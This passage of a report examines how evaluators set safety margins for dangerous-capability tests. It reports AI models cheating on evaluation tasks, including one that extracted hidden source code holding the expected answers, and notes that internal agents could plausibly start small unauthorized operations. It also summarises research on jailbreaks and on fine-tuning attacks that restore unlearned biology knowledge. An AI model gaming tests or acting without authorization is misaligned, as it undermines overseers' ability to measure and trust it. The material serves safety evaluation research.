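The first two correspond to future gains and missed ability. Safeguard failures need a different calculation. Suppose a model scores 48 on a dangerous-capability test and its filters stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests. If attackers find a method that reduces this to 90, ten times as many requests get through, but the score is still 48. Adding points to the score would not represent that change. A company that reports one margin for all three uncertainties should therefore explain which part of the risk each allowance applies to.

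Google DeepMind's framework uses very similar language for two of the three. When judging the risk that remains after safeguards, the company may consider capability improvements after the assessment and the chance that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts its mitigations. The list omits under-elicitation, which the company addresses elsewhere by calling for conservative tests.

The Code's reference to historical accuracy suggests one way to size a margin. A developer could retest its models later with better methods and record how far the original scores fell below the new ones. Tampering experiments produce the same kind of evidence sooner, since an evaluator can compare a model's prompted and fine-tuned scores on the same day. The Code would allow a developer to use either method, but it does not mention open-weight models as a basis for the margin.

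Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, extra computation, scaffolding, tools and better prompts. Another appendix, on resources for evaluators, provides for access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

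The Code also limits how much elicitation it demands by asking developers to match the abilities of likely misusers. A company that believes no outsider can obtain its weights may argue that full fine-tuning exceeds any realistic attack, but the strength of that argument depends on the company's security.

Under Appendix 2.2, a developer may be able to do less testing if it shows that a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks it already considers acceptable. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide" margin when models are compared. If tests miss the same amount of ability in both models, the errors cancel out, but if they miss more in the new model, the comparison understates how much more capable it is. For example, if both models score 50 but the tests missed 5 points of the old model's ability and 15 of the new one's, the true scores are 55 and 65, and the comparison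 misses a 10-point increase. This pattern is plausible because the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more from extra computation.

Measure 7.2 requires a company to give the AI Office details of its safety margins as part of its justification for accepting a model's risks, which should let officials ask how the company arrived at them. But the Code gives no number or method of calculation, so one company could choose 2 points and another 20 for the same test, and each could call its choice appropriate. A single number for every risk would not work, because points on different tests are not comparable. The Code could still have required a common procedure, such as reporting the largest gain that any additional elicitation method produced.

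### Putting the requirement into practice

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's requirements into a template, written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, with sample language and blanks for a real company to fill in. In an outline prepared in November, METR (2025) asks for state-of-the-art elicitation, to avoid underestimating a model, and for "appropriate safety margins". METR has measured elicitation gaps in its own evaluations, but the outline, like the Code, leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

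Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both signed the Code, but neither company's current framework gives or derives a numerical margin for missed ability. The AI Office may still have such figures, because the Code does not require companies to publish their Model Reports in full. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. When California's transparency law was about to take effect, Anthropic said that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover that law and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

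Developers may have a legal reason to avoid precise numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises a 15-point margin and applies 10, the violation is much easier to prove than if it had promised only an "appropriate" margin. Regulators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every developer to state a number, so that companies willing to be specific would not take on more legal risk than the rest.

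Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the median was 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that area would have scored 39%, the lowest such figure among the four areas they assessed, compared with 75% in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while methods of analysing AI risk may still need to be developed. That fits Anthropic's explanation for giving up its sixfold buffer.

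The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it or whether it is any good. They also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, a reason that mainly concerns future models. A company could follow that advice, leave a wide margin for its next generation of models, and still underestimate the capabilities of the model it has just tested.

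The assessment also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Anthropic at least published its reasons for dropping the sixfold buffer, so readers can dispute them. The company was probably right that nobody could defend exactly six, but a buffer can be useful without being exact. If Anthropic had kept the number and openly called it provisional, outsiders would have had something to check.

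Neither Anthropic's framework (version 3.4) nor Google DeepMind's (version 3.1) cites tampering results from open-weight models as a basis for a margin. OpenAI comes closest with its instruction to fine-tune models before releasing their weights, but this is a rule for testing those models, and OpenAI does not apply the measured gain to closed ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both discuss tampering as a security problem. Anthropic recommends that, once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, developers should be able to argue that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. Google DeepMind warns that anyone who can modify a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. Both companies therefore plan for attackers who can do more with a model than its ordinary users can, but neither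 framework includes an estimate of how much more.

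## How outside evaluators have estimated and justified a margin

Developers and the EU Code have left the size of the margin to judgement. Outside evaluators have tried to measure it, and METR made the clearest early attempt. In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out seriously harmful tasks from start to finish without relying on people. In a companion experiment, METR estimated how much a model's score might rise with further elicitation.

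### METR's 2024 protocol

METR designed the protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The team first uses development tasks to improve the model's fine-tuning, prompts and tools. It should stop only when another team could not quickly and predictably do better. It then runs the model on separate test tasks to see whether the improvements carry over. The computing budget for each attempt is at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task.

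The tasks fall into seven levels according to how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level above takes about four times as long as the one below, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The team averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. It converts L into a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on all tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. This gives an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours.

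Adding 0.5 to L doubles H, because 4^0.5 = 2. The model in the example would go from 1.7 hours to 3.4. A fixed margin in L is therefore a safety factor on H. Fairly small gains, such as ten extra percentage points on each of five levels, are enough to double the horizon.

Next, the team raises the score to allow for what could happen after the test, and compares the result with thresholds. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. A developer has to allow for fine-tuning by others before releasing a model's weights, and for the effect of scale before training a larger version. METR offered its companion experiment as a rough source for the elicitation part of the adjustment. Because the adjustment is a separate step, readers can see the measured score, the allowance and the threshold, and object to any of them.

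METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds, but it proposed one provisional bound. If the measured horizon was under one hour (an L of about 2.95), it seemed unlikely that keeping, using or deploying the model, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The 0.1% came from an example of a tolerable risk, in which a company accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe over its lifetime, so its next few models can account for only a small part of that.

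No calculation connects the 0.1% figure to the one-hour bound. The bound applies to the measured score, so the gap between hour-long tasks and real danger had to cover both missed ability and a fourfold scale-up, and METR didn't say how much it allowed for each. The bound was defensible in 2024 as a deliberately cautious rule for clearing weak models. It is little use now, because leading models passed one hour some time ago and it can't be used to assess a model with a horizon of three or thirty hours.

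### The GPT-4 experiment

METR's companion experiment used 195 tasks in 12 families, including building simple web servers, repairing broken servers, completing hacking exercises and answering difficult science questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off.

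With a simple agent, GPT-4 succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30±6%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, calculated from unrounded scores, which is about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by changing the prompt format and adding tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to rate possible actions. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and took the one with the highest rating. Together these changes raised the success rate by a further 8 points, to 38±6%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

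Which gain to use as a margin depends on whether the evaluator tested a raw or a finished model. OpenAI's 26 points would be a reasonable margin for someone who tested only a raw model and wanted to know what ordinary post-training would add. An evaluator who tests a finished model has already captured that gain, so adding the 26 points would count it twice. The relevant figure for a finished model is the 8 points, which estimates what a second competent team can add after the developer has done its own work.

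If a model gained 8 points on average across METR's seven levels, L would rise by 0.56 and the horizon would roughly double. A gain of 26 points would multiply the horizon by about 12. Using 26 points when the correct gain is 8 would therefore make the margin, expressed as a multiplier on the horizon, about six times too large.

The lack of statistical significance does not justify a margin of zero either. If the two error ranges are independent, the gain is 8 points, plus or minus about 8.5, so the data are consistent with anything from no improvement to about 16 points. Someone setting a cautious margin would consider the top of that range. A 16-point gain across all seven levels would multiply the horizon by nearly five.

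METR gave reasons why its figures might be too high. It had chosen tasks whose difficulty would reveal differences between these agents, and for some task families it checked beforehand that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task. A broader set, with more tasks that were trivial or impossible for every agent, would have shown smaller gains. METR had also spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so some of the 26 points may reflect a poor starting score.

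The 8 points could also be too low. METR's tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to improve its models at dangerous work, which would leave easier gains there for someone else. METR also did not try several obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Because the models were closed, METR could fine-tune them only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed one kind of training and probably adjusted only a small share of the weights. METR thought that full access to the weights might give substantially better results. The 8 points therefore measure what prompting, tools, extra computation and limited fine-tuning added, rather than a tampering gap.

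The necessary margin also depends on the agent the evaluator starts with. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent on the same model. An evaluator starting with either would have needed a margin larger than 8 points to reach the same final score. The experiment supports a margin of roughly ten points for a well-tested model of that generation on tasks like these, but it supports few conclusions beyond that.

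### Separating fixable failures from real ones

Repeating such an experiment for every model would be expensive. In its elicitation guidelines, METR suggested the cheaper approach of reading the failed attempts and asking which ones a little more work would fix. It classed failures such as refusals and badly formatted prompts as spurious, because they have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs fall in between, since a fix for one task may cause trouble on others.

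During the final test, evaluators fix spurious failures or count them as successes. They leave real failures alone if good-faith efforts on the development tasks haven't solved them. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR recommended checking these declarations later, by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the forecast with what the model eventually did. Without such checks, the declaration rests only on the evaluators' judgment of their own work. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

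Later in 2024, METR applied the classification to 152 failed attempts by GPT-4o. It judged 78 (51%) spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. METR then took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It went back to that point in each run and resampled the model's next action until the mistake disappeared. Four of the ten then succeeded. Half of the rest failed because the model got stuck repeating itself, which might also be fixable.

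These figures give a rough margin. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 attempts. If 51% of the failures are spurious and 40% of those would succeed once repaired, the score rises from 40 to about 52. Counting every spurious failure as a success would raise it to about 71. The 40% is very uncertain because it comes from four successes in ten runs. The true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%, which would put the margin between 4 and 23 points. METR had also chosen the ten runs from tasks where it expected spurious failures.

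This approach gives each model its own margin without requiring access to the weights, but it can only allow for failures that look fixable in a transcript. METR lists missing knowledge of a subject as a real failure, so an evaluator reading the unlearned Llama's wrong answers about biology would probably have made no allowance for the knowledge that tampering recovered. The guidelines call for fine-tuning during development, which might have revealed this knowledge, but an evaluator with black-box access would have had to skip that step.

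METR also evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, but it set no margin for them. They scored no higher than the best public model METR had tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. These were sound reasons to withhold a bound, but decision-makers had no number to use.

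### Time horizons and forecasts

METR now usually reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. It estimates this by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths instead of adding up levels. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

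METR looked for errors large enough to change its conclusion, rather than adding a set amount for missed ability. Removing seven faulty tasks raised its time-horizon estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting runs in which the model had cheated as successes as well raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, roughly double the original. Using OpenAI's own Codex scaffold appeared to lower the horizon to under an hour. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. These assurances are useful evidence because a developer has good commercial reasons to find such techniques, but they cover only what the developer already knows, and OpenAI had an interest in a favourable report.

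Most of the margin in that report was for future models. METR combined its uncertainty about the current horizon with its uncertainty about how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, a horizon it considered too short for the dangers it was studying. The forecast is well documented and can be checked, but the factor of five covers only statistical noise and expected progress, not ability that the tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had missed.

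In February 2026, METR also tested whether its usual scaffolds limit models' performance by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models (METR, 2026). METR's ReAct scaffold has the model act, look at the result and act again. Its Triframe scaffold generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex with GPT-5 beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

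That is good evidence against adding a large margin just because an evaluator has not used the developer's product. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could build, because people mostly check in on Claude Code and Codex while using them, and no one does this in METR's tasks. Early results also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so an evaluator who uses one scaffold for every model may underestimate some of them.

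The test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 went less well. METR (2026) had more access than it did for GPT-4, including the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

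| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

A run in which a model cheats does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, far more than any elicitation margin METR had measured. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other results from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

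Sol also provides a partial check on the 2025 forecast. On METR's standard scoring, Sol's result of 11.3 hours in June was below METR's worst-case forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes for April, but the confidence interval extends well above that forecast. METR had revised its task set in between, and even the revised set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. When few unsolved tasks remain, better elicitation can't raise a score much, so a margin becomes hard to measure.

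### Figures from the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has published the most direct recent measurements of under-elicitation. It found that a larger token budget raised the estimated hacking horizon from about 2 hours to 14, which is equivalent to a safety factor of 7 for anyone who tests only at the lower budget. Like METR's 8 points, this factor comes from applying a stronger method to the same models.

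McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, made similar measurements for AISI in areas other than cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work so that the models could continue past their usual memory limit, and repeated chances to submit an answer. They compared the success rate at the largest budget with the rate at the budget evaluators typically use.

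| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

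The two largest averages have spreads of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gain on TerminalBench is partly due to the large starting budget. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A margin for limited computation therefore has to depend on the budget at which the evaluator stopped as well as on the subject.

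The margin should also depend on what feedback an attacker would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. Someone attacking a computer can usually see whether an exploit worked, so the larger kind of gain is realistic there, but someone following a model's advice on biology may not find out for weeks whether it was right.

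Multiplying by a factor such as 7 can fail completely on long tasks. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, and multiplying that result by 7 would still give zero. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether models still solve harder tasks as the token budget grows. For deciding whether a model is dangerous, this seems better than testing with a small budget and applying a standard factor.

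McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques and describe the gains as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. All ten models in the cyber part of the study were still improving at 50 million tokens. The measurements are strong evidence that a margin for restricted computation should be above zero, and well above it in some fields, but they don't include what fine-tuning would add.

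AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports evidence, found with the private AI evaluation company Irregular, that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' hacking ability. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which AISI defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $50 each and two succeed, each success costs $500. This measure gives evaluators a reason to leave out gains that no plausible attacker could afford. The limit on what attackers can afford needs regular updating because the price of computation keeps falling.

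### Caveats and requests for access

Evaluators who have not measured a gap usually describe it in words. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), based on tests of more than 30 models, warns in its appendix that the institute may be underestimating the ceiling of capabilities, particularly against attackers. It explains that AISI often could not fine-tune the models, did not use as much computation as possible and did not always build special scaffolds. Naming these causes helps, but readers cannot tell from the warning how large a margin to add.

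One figure in the same report could have given a sense of scale. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over a basic agent using the best available model. The difference shrank in AISI's later tests, consistent with METR's comparison of scaffolds, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy. A scaffolding margin based on the 2024 figure might now be too large, though a margin for computation from that year would probably be too small.

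AISI has also tried to shrink the gap. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its researchers that covers baselines, pilot studies, prompts, tools and the reporting of failed experiments. It mentions elicitation gains of the size that Davidson and colleagues reported, but uses them to argue for careful testing, not to set a margin. The checklist makes evaluators less likely to miss an easy improvement, but it can't help with methods that require access they lack.

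METR has increasingly sought that access. According to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says the access let it state this bound without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Evidence about how companies use and monitor their models can justify a conclusion about risk even when the capability score is uncertain. But the bound depends on the companies' safeguards, so it would not apply to someone who stole the weights.

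In 2025, METR tested open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. It spent about one working day eliciting each model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might work much better. Access did not limit these tests. With open-weight models, an evaluator can also fine-tune every weight and measure what METR could only guess at for GPT-4.

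## How far fine-tuning recovers suppressed knowledge in open-weight models

Che and colleagues measured this on one open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used prompts and tampering to attack 65 versions of the model that were trained to lose their knowledge of hazardous biology. For seven of the eight suppression methods, tampering restored most of the lost score. Tampering with the original model, which had no knowledge suppressed, raised its score by about one point.

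### The models and the attacks

Che and colleagues saved eight copies of the model at even intervals during training for each of the eight unlearning methods, and added one public model from another team. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains a model to do badly on hazardous text and well on harmless text. RMU, RMU+LAT, representation noising (RepNoise) and representation rerouting (RR) all disturb the activations that hazardous text produces. ELM trains the model to answer as if it knew nothing about hazardous subjects. PB&J removes the parts of the model's activations that matter most for hazardous text and least for ordinary text. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks to help it resist real ones.

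A method can lower the biology score just by breaking the model, so Che and colleagues also gave each model an unlearning score:

(fall in biology score − fall in general usefulness) / (original biology score − 25%)

A model scores 1 if it does no better than chance on biology and is as useful as before. Half of the usefulness measure comes from MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers, and the rest from two multiple-choice exams. Representation rerouting lowered the model's biology score by 44 points and its usefulness by about 1 point. Dividing the difference of 43 by 45, the drop that would bring the model to chance on biology, gives 0.96, the best result in the study.

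Five of the attacks were input attacks, which change only the prompt. Three searched automatically for text that raised the model's score, one used text proposed by a second language model, and one used a short passage written by hand. Each had to use the same text for every question, which made it harder to force particular answers.

The other six were tampering attacks. Two added patterns to the model's activations, one deleted the weights that seemed to matter least, and three fine-tuned the model. Of those three, one used full fine-tuning on biology papers, one used LoRA on biology papers, and one used LoRA on Wikipedia articles.

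According to the paper's main text, every fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The appendix, however, lists four runs of 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples, so the 16-step limit may not hold for every score. Even so, by the paper's count, each fine-tuning attack used far fewer passes through the model than any of the automated prompt attacks, which used at least 630.

### Scores before and after attack

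For each method, the table shows the version with the highest unlearning score. The first three columns show percent accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
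| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.85 |

Prompt-only tests can wrongly suggest that a model has lost knowledge. After representation rerouting, five prompt attacks raised the score from 26% to at most 28%, but tampering raised it to 66%, close to the original 70%.

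Prompts raised the unmodified model's score from 70% to 75%, while tampering raised it only to 71%. The test has just under 1,300 questions, so the standard error is about 1.3 points and the one-point rise could easily be noise. The large gains from tampering therefore depend on somebody having suppressed the knowledge first, which matters for anyone using those gains to set a safety margin.

The gain from prompts was also a poor guide to the gain from tampering. RMU gained more than RepNoise from prompts (8 points against 1) but less from tampering (31 against 36). An evaluator with black-box access therefore can't estimate what tampering would recover by scaling up the gain from prompts.

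Tampering raised TAR's score only to 36%. Che and colleagues consider this resistance unremarkable because the TAR model could barely write a coherent answer (its MT-Bench score was 1.2) and would be of little use to an attacker.

GradDiff had damaged its model about as badly, yet fine-tuning raised that model from 25% to 67%. Some of this gain may come from repairing general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which ran fine-tuning attacks on unlearned versions of four models, reports one case in which fine-tuning partly repaired a broken model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. Three broken versions of Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, stayed broken and gained at most about one point. The same study found that models barely changed by unlearning gained essentially nothing from fine-tuning, as with the unmodified Llama.

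### Recovered knowledge or new learning

A model may score higher after fine-tuning because it already had the knowledge, or because the fine-tuning taught it something. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the second effect in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, then tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model's original training predated the data, so it could not have known about either group. Its score on the second group still rose significantly, apparently because it had picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

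Optimized prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues considered an earlier attack that used a 100-token prefix to reach nearly 55% on the biology questions. A prefix of that length, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, can hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55), so the prefix could, in principle, have contained those answers. To test this, they trained a copy of a model on the test questions, optimized a prefix on that copy, and then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

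New learning probably explains little of the recovery in Che and colleagues' table, however. If a 40-point gain came from new knowledge in a few dozen biology papers, the same papers should have raised the unmodified model's score by more than a point. No unlearned model scored above 71% after tampering, as one would expect if fine-tuning restores old knowledge and adds little. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on just five harmless examples raised an RMU model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

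The choice of answer format is a more serious problem. Feng and colleagues graded models both by the letter they chose and by the probability they assigned to the full text of each answer. Fine-tuned models usually returned to their original accuracy on letter choice but not on full-text probability, especially when the unlearning method was outside Che and colleagues' eight. One prompt attack reached 53.9% when the model picked letters but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. A recovered WMDP score of 66% therefore shows only that a model can recognize many correct answers again, and an attacker would need more than that.

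### Fine-tuning as a conservative estimate

Evaluators want to know how a model will hold up against prompt attacks that don't exist yet. Che and colleagues used their five input attacks as stand-ins for these future attacks. On each model, they compared the best of the five with the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one full and one LoRA. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models.

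Researchers at AISI then ran a private input attack whose details most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Che and colleagues describe fine-tuning as giving a conservative estimate of what prompts can elicit from a model. If a suppressed model reaches 66% after fine-tuning, their results suggest that prompts alone will probably not take it higher. An evaluator who assumes that prompts could reach 66% may therefore overestimate the danger but is unlikely to underestimate it.

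Casper (2025), one of the study's leaders, argues in a talk about it, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, that this makes fine-tuning valuable for closed models too. If a closed model stays safe after its evaluator fine-tunes it, prompts should be less likely to elicit unsafe behavior. The argument supports fine-tuning the closed model itself, but it doesn't show that evaluators could instead use a gap measured on another model.

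A particular fine-tuning run can easily miss something that a clever prompt finds, as happened on five models with the AISI attack. Feng and colleagues call fine-tuning an upper bound on the other attacks because, in principle, someone free to set every weight could make a model behave as if a successful prompt were already in place. That argument applies to the best possible fine-tuning, but evaluators run only a few short versions. Estimates from fine-tuning have tended to be conservative so far, but that pattern may not hold for the next prompt.

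The count of 64 out of 65 also overstates the evidence, because all the models descend from the same Llama and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs. They are closer to eight or nine independent cases. The unmodified Llama, which is not one of the 65, does not fit the pattern, because its best input attack beat its best tampering attack by 75% to 71%.

### The same comparison with jailbreaks

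Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with refusals instead of missing knowledge. They took nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the original, and measured how much 11 attacks increased their compliance with harmful requests. Eight were trained to refuse such requests, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with anything.

Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which, like the unmodified Llama in the biology tests, had little suppressed behaviour for fine-tuning to bring out. The conservative estimate seems to work mainly where training has suppressed knowledge or behaviour, and an evaluator may not know whether a given model has been trained this way.

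Tampering generally did not outperform Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that was stronger than the other prompt attacks. Cascade works over several turns of conversation, while the others used single messages. Models that were more vulnerable to tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to Cascade. Che and colleagues did not combine fine-tuning with a long conversation, which might have done better than either alone. A real attacker could hold a conversation with any chatbot, so a margin based on single-message tests of a fine-tuned model may be too small.

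### What one attack reveals about another

Each of the 65 models has 11 results, one for each attack. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of these results that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation in the biology experiments, and three accounted for 96% in the jailbreaking experiments, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. The results of the input attacks were especially similar, with pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97.

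The most important combination separated fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. An evaluator who has run four prompt attacks will usually learn little from a fifth, but can learn something new from one fine-tuning run.

Tampering results also improved predictions of how well the most successful input attack would do. Che and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the models from all but one of the unlearning methods, tested it on the models from the remaining method, and repeated this for each method. The best formula using results from four input attacks reached r = 0.77. When the four could include tampering attacks, the best formula reached r = 0.83.

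If those figures are correlations, as the main text describes them, the share of variation explained rose from 59% to 69%. The appendix reports the same analysis as R², which is already the share explained, so the rise would be from 77% to 83%. The improvement is modest either way. Che and colleagues think the experiment understates the value of tampering, because the input attacks resembled one another more than future attacks are likely to resemble today's. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it. Tampering did not consistently help predict how well the average input attack would do, as opposed to the most successful one.

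Some attacks that recovered less knowledge predicted the success of prompts better than those that recovered the most. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia both tracked the results of prompting attacks, including the AISI attack, fairly well. Fine-tuning on biology papers tended to give higher scores than prompting but tracked its results less closely. An evaluator might use the gentler methods to forecast what prompts will do and the stronger ones to set a cautious limit.

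These relationships weakened when the test changed. AISI also ran its own biology evaluation on the models, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP scores. After allowing for that overlap, Che and colleagues found that gains from tampering on WMDP were mostly weak predictors of results on the AISI test. A gap measured on one test may therefore not apply to another, even within biology.

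Che and colleagues also acknowledge that everything in the study derives from one model with 8 billion parameters, and that other models may behave differently. Prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms despite producing similar results. The researchers add that nobody yet knows how best to turn such evaluations into practical recommendations, and they do not propose a safety margin.

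### TamperBench and larger models

*TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, mostly between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, some with added defences against tampering. The researchers tried nine attacks, with 40 combinations of settings for nearly every pairing of model and attack. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test.

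That last condition matters because careless tampering can make a model much less capable. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged might agree to every harmful request but give little useful help.

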